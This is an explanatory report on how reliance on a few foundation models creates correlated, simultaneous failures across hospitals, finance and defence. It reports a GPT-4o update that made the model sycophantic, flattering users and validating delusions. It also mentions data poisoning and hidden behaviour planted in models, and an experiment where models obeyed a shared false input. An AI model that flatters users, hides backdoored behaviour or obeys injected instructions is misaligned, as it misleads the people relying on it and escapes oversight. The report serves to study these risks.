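# Dependence on a Few Foundation Models as a National Security Risk

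## Foundation models, concentration and single points of failure

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and adapted to many uses. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Hospitals, emergency services, armed forces and automated systems increasingly rely on the same few foundation models, for tasks as different as writing up a consultation and sifting intelligence. This shared dependence is a national security risk because a single fault, outage, cut-off or act of tampering can simultaneously affect all the organisations that depend on one model or one company's models.

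### One model, many users

Developers build a foundation model by "pretraining" it on vast amounts of text, images or other data, which requires heavy spending on computing power and skilled staff. Developers or their customers can then "fine-tune" the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples from one task (Vipra and Korinek, 2023, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*). Fine-tuning starts from the original model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during pretraining. A medical version and a legal version of one model can therefore share a flaw from the original model.

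Most users never hold a copy of the model they use. The provider, the company that develops the model and supplies access to it, keeps the parameters on its own servers or in the data centres of a cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. A customer's software sends a request over the internet, and the server runs the model and returns the answer. Thousands of customers can use identical copies, and when the provider changes the model, it can change for all of them. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record members discussing how little control financial firms may have over such updates, which vendors often introduce at short notice. Open-weight models are the exception because anyone can download their parameters and run them on their own computers.

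Products sold under different brands can run on the same model, because a company can put its own name, screen design and instructions on a model it rents. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) traced such ties through more than 13,000 public documents. It shows OpenAI's models inside Microsoft's products and inside the platform that IBM's consultants use with clients. It also shows ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reaching OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud. A ministry that buys one assistant from Microsoft and another from IBM may believe it has two independent systems when both run on the same model.

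### The terms

Engineers call a component a single point of failure if its failure stops or corrupts everything that depends on it. If a hospital's dictation, triage and bed-planning software all send their requests to one model, that model is a single point of failure. A common-cause failure occurs when one cause makes several systems fail at once, as when a flood ruins both the main generator and the spare beside it. Adding a spare removes a single point of failure, but the spare adds little protection if the same event can disable it too.

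Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers use the same model, or models with shared components. If ten employers screen applicants with one model and it misjudges a good candidate, all ten will turn her away. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) draws on work by Kleinberg and Raghavan to explain the danger: a few common models replace the scattered, unrelated mistakes of many human decision-makers with shared ones. The paper compares this to a region that plants a single crop and starves when one blight arrives.

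Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong, as when a doctor sees a fracture on a scan but still signs off the software's "no fracture". A fallback is the procedure, model or staff that takes over when the usual model is unavailable or distrusted, such as printed question cards for an emergency dispatcher. Lock-in occurs when changing supplier would take so much time or money that the user stays, as a hospital might if a new model meant a year of testing and retraining.

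### Four routes from one model to many users

A shared dependence can do harm by four routes, and they differ in what the affected users must have in common.

| Route | What the users experience | What they must share |
|---|---|---|
| The model is wrong | A false or biased answer that looks normal | The model, or models with common components or training data |
| The model is unavailable | No answer, or a late one | A provider, cloud or network; the models may differ |
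| Access is withdrawn | A deliberate refusal of service | A provider, or a government with power over their providers; the models may differ |
| Someone has tampered with the model | Answers that an attacker has shaped | The model, its training data or the channel that delivers it |

Organisations that use the same model are exposed to the same errors and tampering, even if they run it separately. Two hospitals that download the same open-weight model and run it on their own machines share no provider or cloud, but they share the model's mistakes and any hidden behaviour that an attacker trained into it. Outages and cut-offs depend instead on who supplies the models and where they run. Two agencies may use different models and still lose both within an hour because both run in one company's data centres, or within a week because one government has ordered the providers to stop supplying them.

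This is why no single precaution covers all four. A local copy keeps working when the provider's servers fail, but it makes the same errors as the provider's model. A second company's model protects against errors only to the extent that the two models make mistakes on different cases, and it protects against outages only if it runs on separate infrastructure.

The routes also differ in how quickly people notice a failure. Users notice an outage within minutes, but a wrong answer may go undetected for months. Tampering can also be hard to detect, because an attacker who has altered a model has good reason to leave its everyday behaviour unchanged.

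### The homogenization argument

In 2023, Vipra and Korinek described the economic risk of "homogenization". They expected businesses to build fine-tuned versions of one model into search, customer service, advertising, design and manufacturing. Any error, vulnerability or failure in that model would then threaten a large amount of economic activity across otherwise largely unrelated industries.

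Vipra and Korinek named three risks of depending on a few foundation models. Downstream models can inherit biases or errors, which may go unnoticed until the models are in use. For example, a model that reads consumer demand through gender stereotypes could lead firms to make too much of some goods and too little of others. Providers can unilaterally deny customers access, and may want to once they compete with them. Attackers can poison the training data, tampering with it to influence the model's outputs, and fine-tuned versions can reproduce the effect. Vipra and Korinek added that the full extent of the danger is hard to determine, because foundation models turn out to have abilities that nobody trained into them. They also doubted that the market would correct these problems, since it tends towards few suppliers.

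The same paper gives reason for caution about the remedy, because a small number of developers may be easier to monitor and competitors in a race may skimp on safety research. Concentration can therefore make a given fault more damaging but perhaps also less likely, and the argument does not establish which effect is larger.

Events have since borne out part of this forecast, though in a form the two economists did not stress. They imagined a provider shutting out its commercial rivals, but in June 2026 the US government intervened on national security grounds over two of Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a directive asking the company to restrict access, while the news site Rudaw reports an order to shut the models down three days after their release. In both accounts, customers' access depended on a government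 decision.

The leading official statement of the risk is narrower. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis written with guidance from more than 100 experts, states that widespread reliance on a small number of models "creates single points of failure". A few models underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, and a fault or vulnerability in one can spread to every application that depends on it. The report adds two points missing from the 2023 homogenization passage. Separately developed models may come to process information in similar ways, so a customer with two providers may have the same weakness in both. Faults are also hard to repair after deployment, because the repair disrupts the work of everyone who uses the model.

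Their passage does not cover outages or withdrawn access. Vipra and Korinek discuss withdrawn access but not outages. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on the rules that keep British financial firms running through disruption, covers outages by listing an "availability incident" alongside correlated failure, systematic bias and an exploited vulnerability. It also explains that each firm acts sensibly when it picks the best model available, but that together these decisions create a weakness no firm chose.

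Nobody can yet calculate how large that weakness is. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) devoted a section to market concentration and single points of failure, and noted that researchers had no established methods for modelling the impact of such a failure. The 2026 edition, which has a narrower scope, covers the subject in only a few paragraphs and offers no such method either.

### How concentrated use is in 2026

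How concentrated the foundation model market is depends heavily on what one counts. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal companies score 1,000. US competition agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

By this measure, Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, finds that use of frontier models is fairly dispersed, with an index near 1,150, about what nine equal providers would produce. The data come from one routing platform, a service through which developers send requests to many companies' models. These developers can switch easily, so the figure is probably a poor guide to the position of a hospital or ministry with a single contract. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds higher concentration in the market for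 model services. The index there fell by 54% from 4,558 in early 2023, which puts it near 2,090 in early 2026, equivalent to about five equal providers. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, but the four largest companies still held 81%. The study classes this as moderate concentration, using an older cut-off of 2,500. Under the current cut-off, the market is still highly concentrated.

Cen and colleagues count business ties instead of sales or requests. Among 1,204 companies with recorded ties that concern AI models, the best-connected tenth hold about 85% of those ties, and concentration across the whole network has tended to rise even as more companies have joined. A tie may be a small trial or a contract that serves millions, so these figures don't measure how much the models are used. The researchers also began their search from 36 model providers, which biases the results towards those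 providers.

Surveys come closer to measuring actual dependence. In finance, Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 76% of industry respondents used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's and 35% used Anthropic's. These shares total 168%, so many firms use more than one provider. However, the three largest cloud companies served more than 80% of the industry, and a firm that runs two models in one cloud is still exposed to that cloud's outages. Among the regulators surveyed, 48% used OpenAI's models, so a supervisor may share the blind spots of the firms it supervises.

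Which chatbot leads depends on who is surveyed. Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) found that Google's Gemini was approved or in use at 55% of US businesses, compared with 48% for ChatGPT and 45% for Microsoft Copilot. Among US adults, Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) found that 44% ever use ChatGPT, 24% Gemini and 6% Claude. Popularity with the public is evidently a bad proxy for importance to the state, since the Pentagon had come to rely on Claude even though it ranked far down Pew's list.

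Jurisdiction over AI computing power is more concentrated than any of these markets. The Next Web (2026) reports a United Nations scientific panel's estimate that the United States controls about three-quarters of the computing power behind the world's leading AI supercomputers, and China roughly 15%. A European hospital that splits its contracts among three American companies would still depend on US government decisions.

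### When a failure becomes a national security matter

Most failures of AI services are a nuisance. A failure becomes a national security matter only when it is large, affects many users at once, disrupts functions that a country cannot do without, and leaves those users with no ready fallback. An outage that stops millions of students from finishing an essay is large and affects them all at once, but it disrupts nothing critical. A faulty model in one emergency department can kill patients, but this is a local disaster that neighbouring hospitals can help contain.

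Simultaneous failures are especially damaging because emergency plans rely on someone nearby being unaffected. A hospital whose systems fail diverts ambulances to the next hospital. If that hospital uses the same model, or a different model in the same data centre, its systems may fail too, leaving it unable to take them.

The harm from losing a foundation model depends on how easily an organisation can replace it. Economic research that Akimitsu reviews found that natural disasters at suppliers hurt customers most when the lost input was specific and hard to replace. For a foundation model, a replacement means another model that the organisation has already tested, or staff who can still do the work by hand. Even a tested model may be unavailable in a widespread outage. If every customer of a failed provider switches to its main rival at once, the rival may not have enough servers. Members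 of the Bank of England's forum were also concerned that computing capacity and expertise are concentrated, which could limit how firms respond when a widely used service fails.

Someone also has to switch to the fallback. After an outage or a cut-off, the need to switch is obvious, but a wrong or corrupted model keeps producing plausible answers, and a hospital or military headquarters may go on using them even though a good alternative is available.

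## How one model's error reaches many decisions at once

A flaw in a shared model must pass through several stages before it causes widespread harm, and people have a chance to stop it during most of those stages. Suppose 200 hospitals use one model to help doctors interpret symptoms. A manufacturer ships all of them a contaminated batch of a common drug, and the early signs of poisoning look like influenza.

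### From flaw to mass error

The model's training data described many cases of influenza and hardly any of this poisoning, so the model tends to answer "influenza" when it receives the early signs. This flaw may hurt no one for years, until the contaminated batch sends patients with the poisoning to 200 hospitals in the same week.

The hospitals send their requests to identical copies of the model, so they get much the same answer. The answers may still differ a little, because providers usually build some randomness into how a model picks its words, and each hospital adds its own instructions and patient records. These differences may make a few of the answers correct.

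A person or another system then has to accept the answer. A doctor who has seen this kind of poisoning before may overrule it, but automation bias makes a tired colleague more likely to approve it. A hospital could have a second AI system check the first, though this helps little if both run on the same model. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) use "monoculture collapse" to describe AI agents built on similar models sharing a weakness to the same input. They also warn of "conformity bias", in which agents reinforce each other's errors and their agreement looks like confirmation.

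Acting on the answer, the hospital sends the patient home with advice to rest. Detection comes last and may take a long time, because each hospital sees one case of influenza that gets worse, which looks like bad luck. The pattern emerges only when someone compares reports from many hospitals. Until then, every new patient with the same signs is likely to get the same wrong answer.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions widespread reports that it had supported outright delusions.

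The flaw came from several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and sided with the users.

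The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had around 500 million active users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

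OpenAI's account doesn't estimate how many people were harmed, so the case is better evidence about reach and timing than about damage. The fault was also unusually easy to spot because it appeared in everyday conversations, where a very large number of people could notice it and complain. Far fewer people would see a fault that appeared only in cases of a rare poisoning. Perhaps more worrying, the people in the trial who were supposed to catch the flaw preferred the flawed version.

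### The same average, a much worst case

A short formula shows what sharing does to the number of errors. Let n be the number of users who face the case, p the probability that any one of them makes the wrong decision, and ρ the error correlation between any two of them. The expected number of errors is np. The variance, which measures how far the actual number tends to stray from that average, is

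Var(number of errors) = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Each user's decision counts as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, so its variance is p(1 − p), and the n decisions together contribute np(1 − p). The variance of the sum also includes a covariance of ρp(1 − p) for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of users. Adding the two parts gives the formula. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent expression for the average behaviour of many AI agents.

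In the hospital example, n is 200. If each hospital has a 1% chance of getting its case wrong, the results are as follows.

| Error correlation (ρ) | Expected errors | Standard deviation | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.4 | Nearly always between zero and five errors |
| 0.3 | 2 | 11 | Usually few or none, occasionally a large cluster |
| 1 | 2 | 20 | No errors 99% of the time, 200 errors 1% of the time |

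Suppose 200 hospitals each have a one in 100 chance of getting a decision wrong. If they err independently, the chance that ten or more get it wrong is below one in 10,000. If they share a model and their errors always coincide, there is a one in 100 chance that all 200 get it wrong. Sharing a model therefore raises the chance of a mass failure, even though the average number of errors stays at two.

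Adding more users does little to reduce the risk when their errors are correlated. If hospitals err independently, the standard deviation of the share that err falls from 0.7 percentage points with 200 hospitals to 0.07 with 20,000. If the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.3, it stays at about 5 percentage points. Ross and colleagues call this a floor because adding more hospitals cannot remove it.

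The formula assumes that every hospital has the same error rate and every pair the same correlation, and it does not determine how likely all the hospitals are to fail at once. If they all receive one common answer 30% of the time and independent answers otherwise, ρ is 0.3 and there is a 0.3% chance that all 200 fail. Other arrangements with the same ρ make a total failure far rarer and a failure of 20 or 50 hospitals more common.

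A shared model may be more accurate than the systems it replaces. If it halved the error rate to 0.5%, the expected number of errors would fall from two to one, but with ρ at 1 there would still be a one in 200 chance that every hospital failed together. Whether the shared model is better overall depends on how much more harm 200 simultaneous errors do than 200 separate ones. In emergencies they probably do more, because the hospitals could no longer rely on each other for help.

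### What sharing does to the correlation

Many organisations share only part of a system, such as its training data or underlying foundation model. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) tested whether partial sharing makes outcomes more alike. They measured how often every model in a group failed the same person, then divided that rate by the rate expected if the failures were unrelated. For example, if two models each fail 10% of people, and their failures are unrelated, we would expect both to fail the same person 1% of the time. If this happens 3% of the time, the ratio is 3.

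The experiments on shared data used German credit records and US census records to train models that predicted such things as whether a person had a job or health insurance. Either all the models learned from the same people's records, or each learned from a separate sample of the same source. Sharing records reliably made the models fail on the same people more often, although there were exceptions and the gap closed as the datasets grew. Error rates were nearly identical in both cases, so a buyer who compared only accuracy would have missed the difference.

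Sharing a foundation model gave mixed results. The researchers used CLIP, an image model, to build systems that judged whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or a necklace. They expected these systems to fail together more often than systems trained from scratch, but they failed together less often. The researchers suggest that CLIP's much broader training kept the systems from picking up quirks of the celebrity photographs.

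Failures also coincided more when the researchers left the shared model untouched and trained only a small final layer than when they fine-tuned the whole model. This was true of both CLIP and the language model RoBERTa. However, a method that left 99.92% of RoBERTa's parameters unchanged produced about as much overlap in failures as full fine-tuning, so the number of shared parameters is a poor guide to that overlap.

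These were small models that predate ChatGPT, and within each group they performed different tasks. The findings apply mainly to organisations that adapt a common model in their own ways, where shared errors are possible but not certain. They give little reason to think that 200 hospitals sending the same question to one unmodified model would avoid making the same error. Using different suppliers does not guarantee different errors either. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes commercial models from several companies failing together more often than expected.

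### When a more accurate algorithm makes the group worse off

In the cases described so far, sharing a model does not change the average quality of decisions. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that sharing an algorithm can lower that average, even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives and there is no unexpected shock.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter or a more accurate algorithm. The firms then choose in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate who is still available. The recruiters make independent mistakes, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking.

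The result depends on two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must be better, on average, than the second. Second, the firm that chooses second must do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate, because the rival is then less likely to have taken the best person. Under these conditions, for any level of recruiter accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will rationally adopt, even though they would hire better people in total if both kept their recruiters.

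The proof depends on the firm that chooses second. If both firms use the algorithm, this firm must take the runner-up from the list its rival has just used, and it loses the benefit of an independent ranking. At some level of accuracy, the algorithm's advantage exactly makes up for that loss, so the firm has no reason to reject the algorithm. But neither firm considers its effect on the other. A rival with a less accurate recruiter would have left better candidates behind, and both firms would have gained. The paradox disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough, since both firms then hire nearly the best people available.

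Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, extended the analysis to many firms and found results both for and against a shared algorithm. For employers, the case against it grows stronger. When many firms judge independently, almost all the jobs go to the best applicants, even if each firm judges badly. An applicant needs only one firm's score to be high enough, and the highest of many noisy scores sorts people well if extreme errors are rare enough. Under a shared algorithm, a single unlucky score shuts a strong applicant out of every firm.

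Applicants fare better. The number of jobs is fixed, so the same number of people find work whether or not firms share an algorithm. Anyone who scores high enough under a shared algorithm qualifies at every firm and can take the job they like most. Peng and Garg therefore reject the common claim that a shared algorithm leaves more people without a job. It does change who is left out, and strong applicants are more likely to be among them.

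Later work suggests that the hiring problem is smaller than it first seemed. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026), the second of whom also co-wrote the 2021 proof, cite a result about firms that can choose between shared and independent rankings. The best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one these firms reach through their own choices, and the gap can be much smaller. They add that a single algorithm could pool many independent estimates and outperform a collection of separate algorithms, though they doubt that this is always practical. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise concludes that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it models.

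### How far the hiring results apply to emergencies

Most of that reassurance depends on scarcity. When an algorithm wrongly rejects one applicant, somebody else gets the job. Correct diagnoses are not scarce in this way, so if the model mistakes poisoning for influenza in 200 patients, no other patient benefits. Hedden and Raghavan draw the same distinction using film awards. Every jury can honour the same actor, so a shared ranking would probably leave more actors without a prize. They expressly leave medicine to future work.

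Kleinberg and Raghavan's paradox arises because one firm must choose from the candidates the other has left. One hospital's diagnosis rarely limits another's, so a more accurate shared model should reduce the expected number of misdiagnoses. The paradox may still apply where emergency services draw on a limited stock of ambulances, intensive-care beds or transport aircraft. If every dispatcher's software ranks the same hospital first, ambulances could queue there while nearby hospitals have empty beds.

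Two lessons do seem to carry over. First, an independent second opinion is valuable, and a patient loses it if the next hospital consults the same model. Second, pooling information can make it harder to learn from mistakes. Hedden and Raghavan studied people who repeatedly choose between two options and always take the one with the better record so far. Over a long enough period, a population that pools all its information is more likely to misidentify the better option than one split into separate groups, because an early run of bad luck can put everyone off the better option, and then nobody tries it again.

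By analogy, if all 200 hospitals follow the model's advice, none tries the treatment that would have exposed the error. A few doctors who ignore the advice might be enough to reveal it, since even a little variety in people's choices can supply the missing information.

### What widens the damage and what contains it

A shared error does more damage when more users both have the flawed model and face a case that triggers the flaw, when they act faster, and when their actions are harder to reverse. Banque de France's *Advisory Scientific Committee publishes report on artificial intelligence and systemic risk* lists five features of AI that, according to scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, might significantly amplify threats to the EU's financial system as a whole: concentration, uniform models, difficulty of monitoring, excessive trust and speed.

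The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, long before language models, shows how much speed matters. A mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, that tracked the S&P 500 share index. Its program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of the two US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length.

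High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, were among the first buyers. They then began passing contracts back and forth, trading more than 27,000 in 14 seconds but increasing their holdings by only about 200, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The fund's program based its selling rate on trading volume, so this activity allowed it to sell faster even though few buyers were keeping the contracts.

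In 13 minutes the program sold about 35,000 contracts, and offers to buy shrank to less than 1% of their morning level. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped trading for five seconds. Prices steadied as soon as trading resumed, and most were back near their earlier levels by 3:08 pm, just over half an hour after the selling began. By then, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities had gone through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

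The crash is evidence of what happens when automated systems react to each other faster than people can intervene. It is not an example of one model's error spreading, because these programs belonged to different owners and did different things. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders followed the same pattern that afternoon as on the three days before, so each system may have looked normal to anyone who checked it separately.

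Ross and colleagues combined shared models with this kind of feedback in a simulated market. When language models traded on accurate information, prices followed the asset's true value more closely as the models' share of trading grew. The researchers then gave every model the same false commentary, in which the value signal was described as 25–30% too high. With only language models trading, prices were five to seven times as far from the true value as with random traders. The market had only one asset, and because the commentary included an instruction to trade on the lower figure, the experiment partly measured how readily the models follow instructions. It still shows that a shared false input can cause models that had kept prices close to the true value to drive them away from it, without any change to the models themselves.

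A five-second trading pause worked in 2010 because the exchange could impose it on everyone and most of the damage was reversible. Prices recovered, and exchanges cancelled many of the worst trades. Hospitals have no equivalent pause that they can impose on 200 separate wards, and deaths are irreversible. When an action can't be undone, the main protection has to be a person or system that first checks the model's answer against evidence the model did not supply.

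### Correcting every copy at once

Defenders of shared models reasonably reply that a provider can correct one model for everyone, whereas 200 separate systems may need 200 separate repairs. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions within hours of deciding that there was a problem. Hedden and Raghavan add that faults may be easier to find when every outcome depends on one algorithm, because investigators don't have to work out the interactions among many systems.

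The formula showing that sharing leaves the average number of errors unchanged covers only a single round of decisions. If the provider learns from the first contaminated batch and repairs the model, a second batch may harm nobody. Over several years, the shared model could then cause fewer errors than 200 systems that each had to be repaired separately. This is a strong argument for sharing when faults are common and their consequences are mild.

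Correcting a shared model helps less in rare and sudden emergencies, because the correction can come only after someone has noticed the fault, and the first round of decisions may already have done all the harm. The GPT-4o rollback ended about five days after the rollout began, even though the fault was easy to see. A corrected model would not help patients whom hospitals had already sent home unless someone also traced them and called them back.

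A central update that can correct every copy of a model can also break them all. The GPT-4o fault arrived in an update that OpenAI meant as an improvement and did not announce proactively because it expected the change to be subtle. OpenAI then rolled the update back carefully to avoid introducing new problems. A central correction also does not reach everyone. A hospital that runs a downloaded copy of an open-weight model keeps the flaw until its staff install a new version.

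## Whether models from different companies fail independently

A hospital that worries about its model's errors can buy a second model from another company and compare their answers. If each model is wrong once in 1,000 cases and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on the same case only once in a million cases. Most of the evidence suggests that the errors are related, which makes shared failures much more common than that.

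### What a few shared failures do to a backup

Nuclear engineers face the same problem with spare pumps and generators. Their simplest tool for it is the beta-factor model, which splits the probability that a component fails, Q, into two parts. A fraction β of its failures have causes that disable every component in the group at once, and the rest affect that component alone. For two channels, meaning two systems that do the same job in parallel, the probability that both fail is

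P(both fail) = βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

The term βQ covers shared causes, and the squared term covers separate failures that happen to coincide. Suppose each channel fails once in 1,000 cases and 10% of failures have a shared cause. Shared causes contribute 0.0001 to the probability that both channels fail, and coincidences contribute only 0.0000008, so both fail about once in 10,000 cases. The second channel cuts the failure rate by a factor of ten, when the buyer expected a factor of 1,000. A third channel would add almost nothing, because in this model a shared cause disables every channel.

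The beta factor model is crude. According to a risk-assessment handbook from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), it covers only individual failures and failures of the whole group, and leaves out failures of some but not all members. Nuclear plants now mostly use models with more parameters. The handbook still considers the beta factor useful where data on shared failures are scarce. Anyone buying two AI models today is in roughly that position.

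The handbook also warns that equipment from different manufacturers may still share a design. It generally puts emergency diesel generators of different makes in one common-cause group, since they are likely to share surroundings and maintenance practices even if their designs differ. As an example of a hidden link, it cites the Sequoyah nuclear plant, where in 1998 the packing failed in both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven feedwater pumps, which had different power sources but similar internal parts.

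### The effective number of models

Some systems pool the answers of several models instead of comparing two. Suppose N models each estimate some quantity, their errors have the same variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. By the variance formula for correlated errors, the variance of their average is σ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N. A group of M independent models would have a variance of σ²/M. Setting the two equal and solving for M gives the effective number of models:

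Effective number = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

As N grows, this approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ.

| Error correlation (ρ) | 2 models | 3 models | 10 models | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 10 | None |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.77 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.4, averaging a thousand models cancels less error than averaging three independent ones. Even this may overstate the benefit of averaging, because the formula covers only errors that vary from case to case. If every model overestimates by the same amount each time, averaging leaves that error unchanged.

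For rare failures, ρ and β are almost equal. Two models that each err with probability p both err with probability p² + ρp(1 − p), so an error rate of one in 1,000 and a ρ of 0.1 again give about one joint failure in 10,000. A ρ of 0.4 would give about one in 2,500, so a second model adds less protection as ρ rises.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Software engineers tried this kind of backup long before language models. In "N-version programming", separate teams each write their own version of the same program, and a voting system takes the majority answer. The method assumes that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

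Researchers asked students at two universities to write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 trial cases, and the researchers then ran all of them on a million more. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But several programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed together. When the researchers asked which parts of the task had been hardest, the students gave very similar answers.

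The result angered some proponents of the method. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson said they had examined one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures. Voting may still help when failures are correlated, and a recent repeat of the experiment gives some idea of how much.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to AI coding agents built on 23 models from several companies and asked for programs in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the trial cases. In the million-case test, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many of the faulty programs drew a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them, which is not always the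 same circle. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs by several companies' agents.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Most of the gain came from outvoting a few very bad programs, since the worst program failed 10,469 times and no group of three failed more than 419 times. At the 95th percentile the difference was small, with 429 failures for single programs and 419 for groups of three. Voting can correct a fault in one program, but if most of the programs make the same mistake, the wrong answer wins the vote.

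A broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar conclusion after testing programs from twelve models on 224 problems. Groups of five programs from different models raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs in a group came from one model, the improvement was only 24% of what independence would have allowed.

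### When two models are wrong, how often do they agree?

Comparing two models exposes an error only if their answers differ. If both models misdiagnose a poisoning as influenza, the hospital has no reason to look further. If one diagnoses influenza and the other a food allergy, both are wrong, but somebody will probably investigate. The key quantity is therefore how often two models give the same wrong answer.

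Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this on an unusually large scale. They used three datasets:

| Dataset | Models | Task | Agreement when both err | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford | 71 | 14,042 multiple-choice questions | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 multiple-choice questions | 42% | 13% |
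| Résumés | 20 | Rating 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The chance figures assume that a model that errs picks a wrong option at random. Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5% of pairs on Helm. For the résumés, the researchers rated 450 of the pairs by hand and measured how far each model's ratings were from the human ones. The models tended to differ from the human ratings in the same direction, with a correlation of about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies.

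Models from different companies can give the same wrong answers. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Two unrelated models may make the same mistake more often than random guessing would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accounted for this by estimating how tempting each question's wrong answers were to the other models in their study. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs of models still made the same mistakes more often than this stricter baseline predicted. The cause of a shared mistake also matters less to a hospital that uses one model to check another than it does to a scientist,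 because the check has failed either way.

Taking a majority vote among many models does not solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote does not reveal which one.

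Shared errors also distort the results when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was stronger for models from the judge's own company. A hospital that audits its main model with a second one may therefore underestimate the main model's error rate.

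### Forecasts and bets

Forecasting tests whether models fail independently without giving them a list of options. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. By the formula above, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, taken from earlier research.

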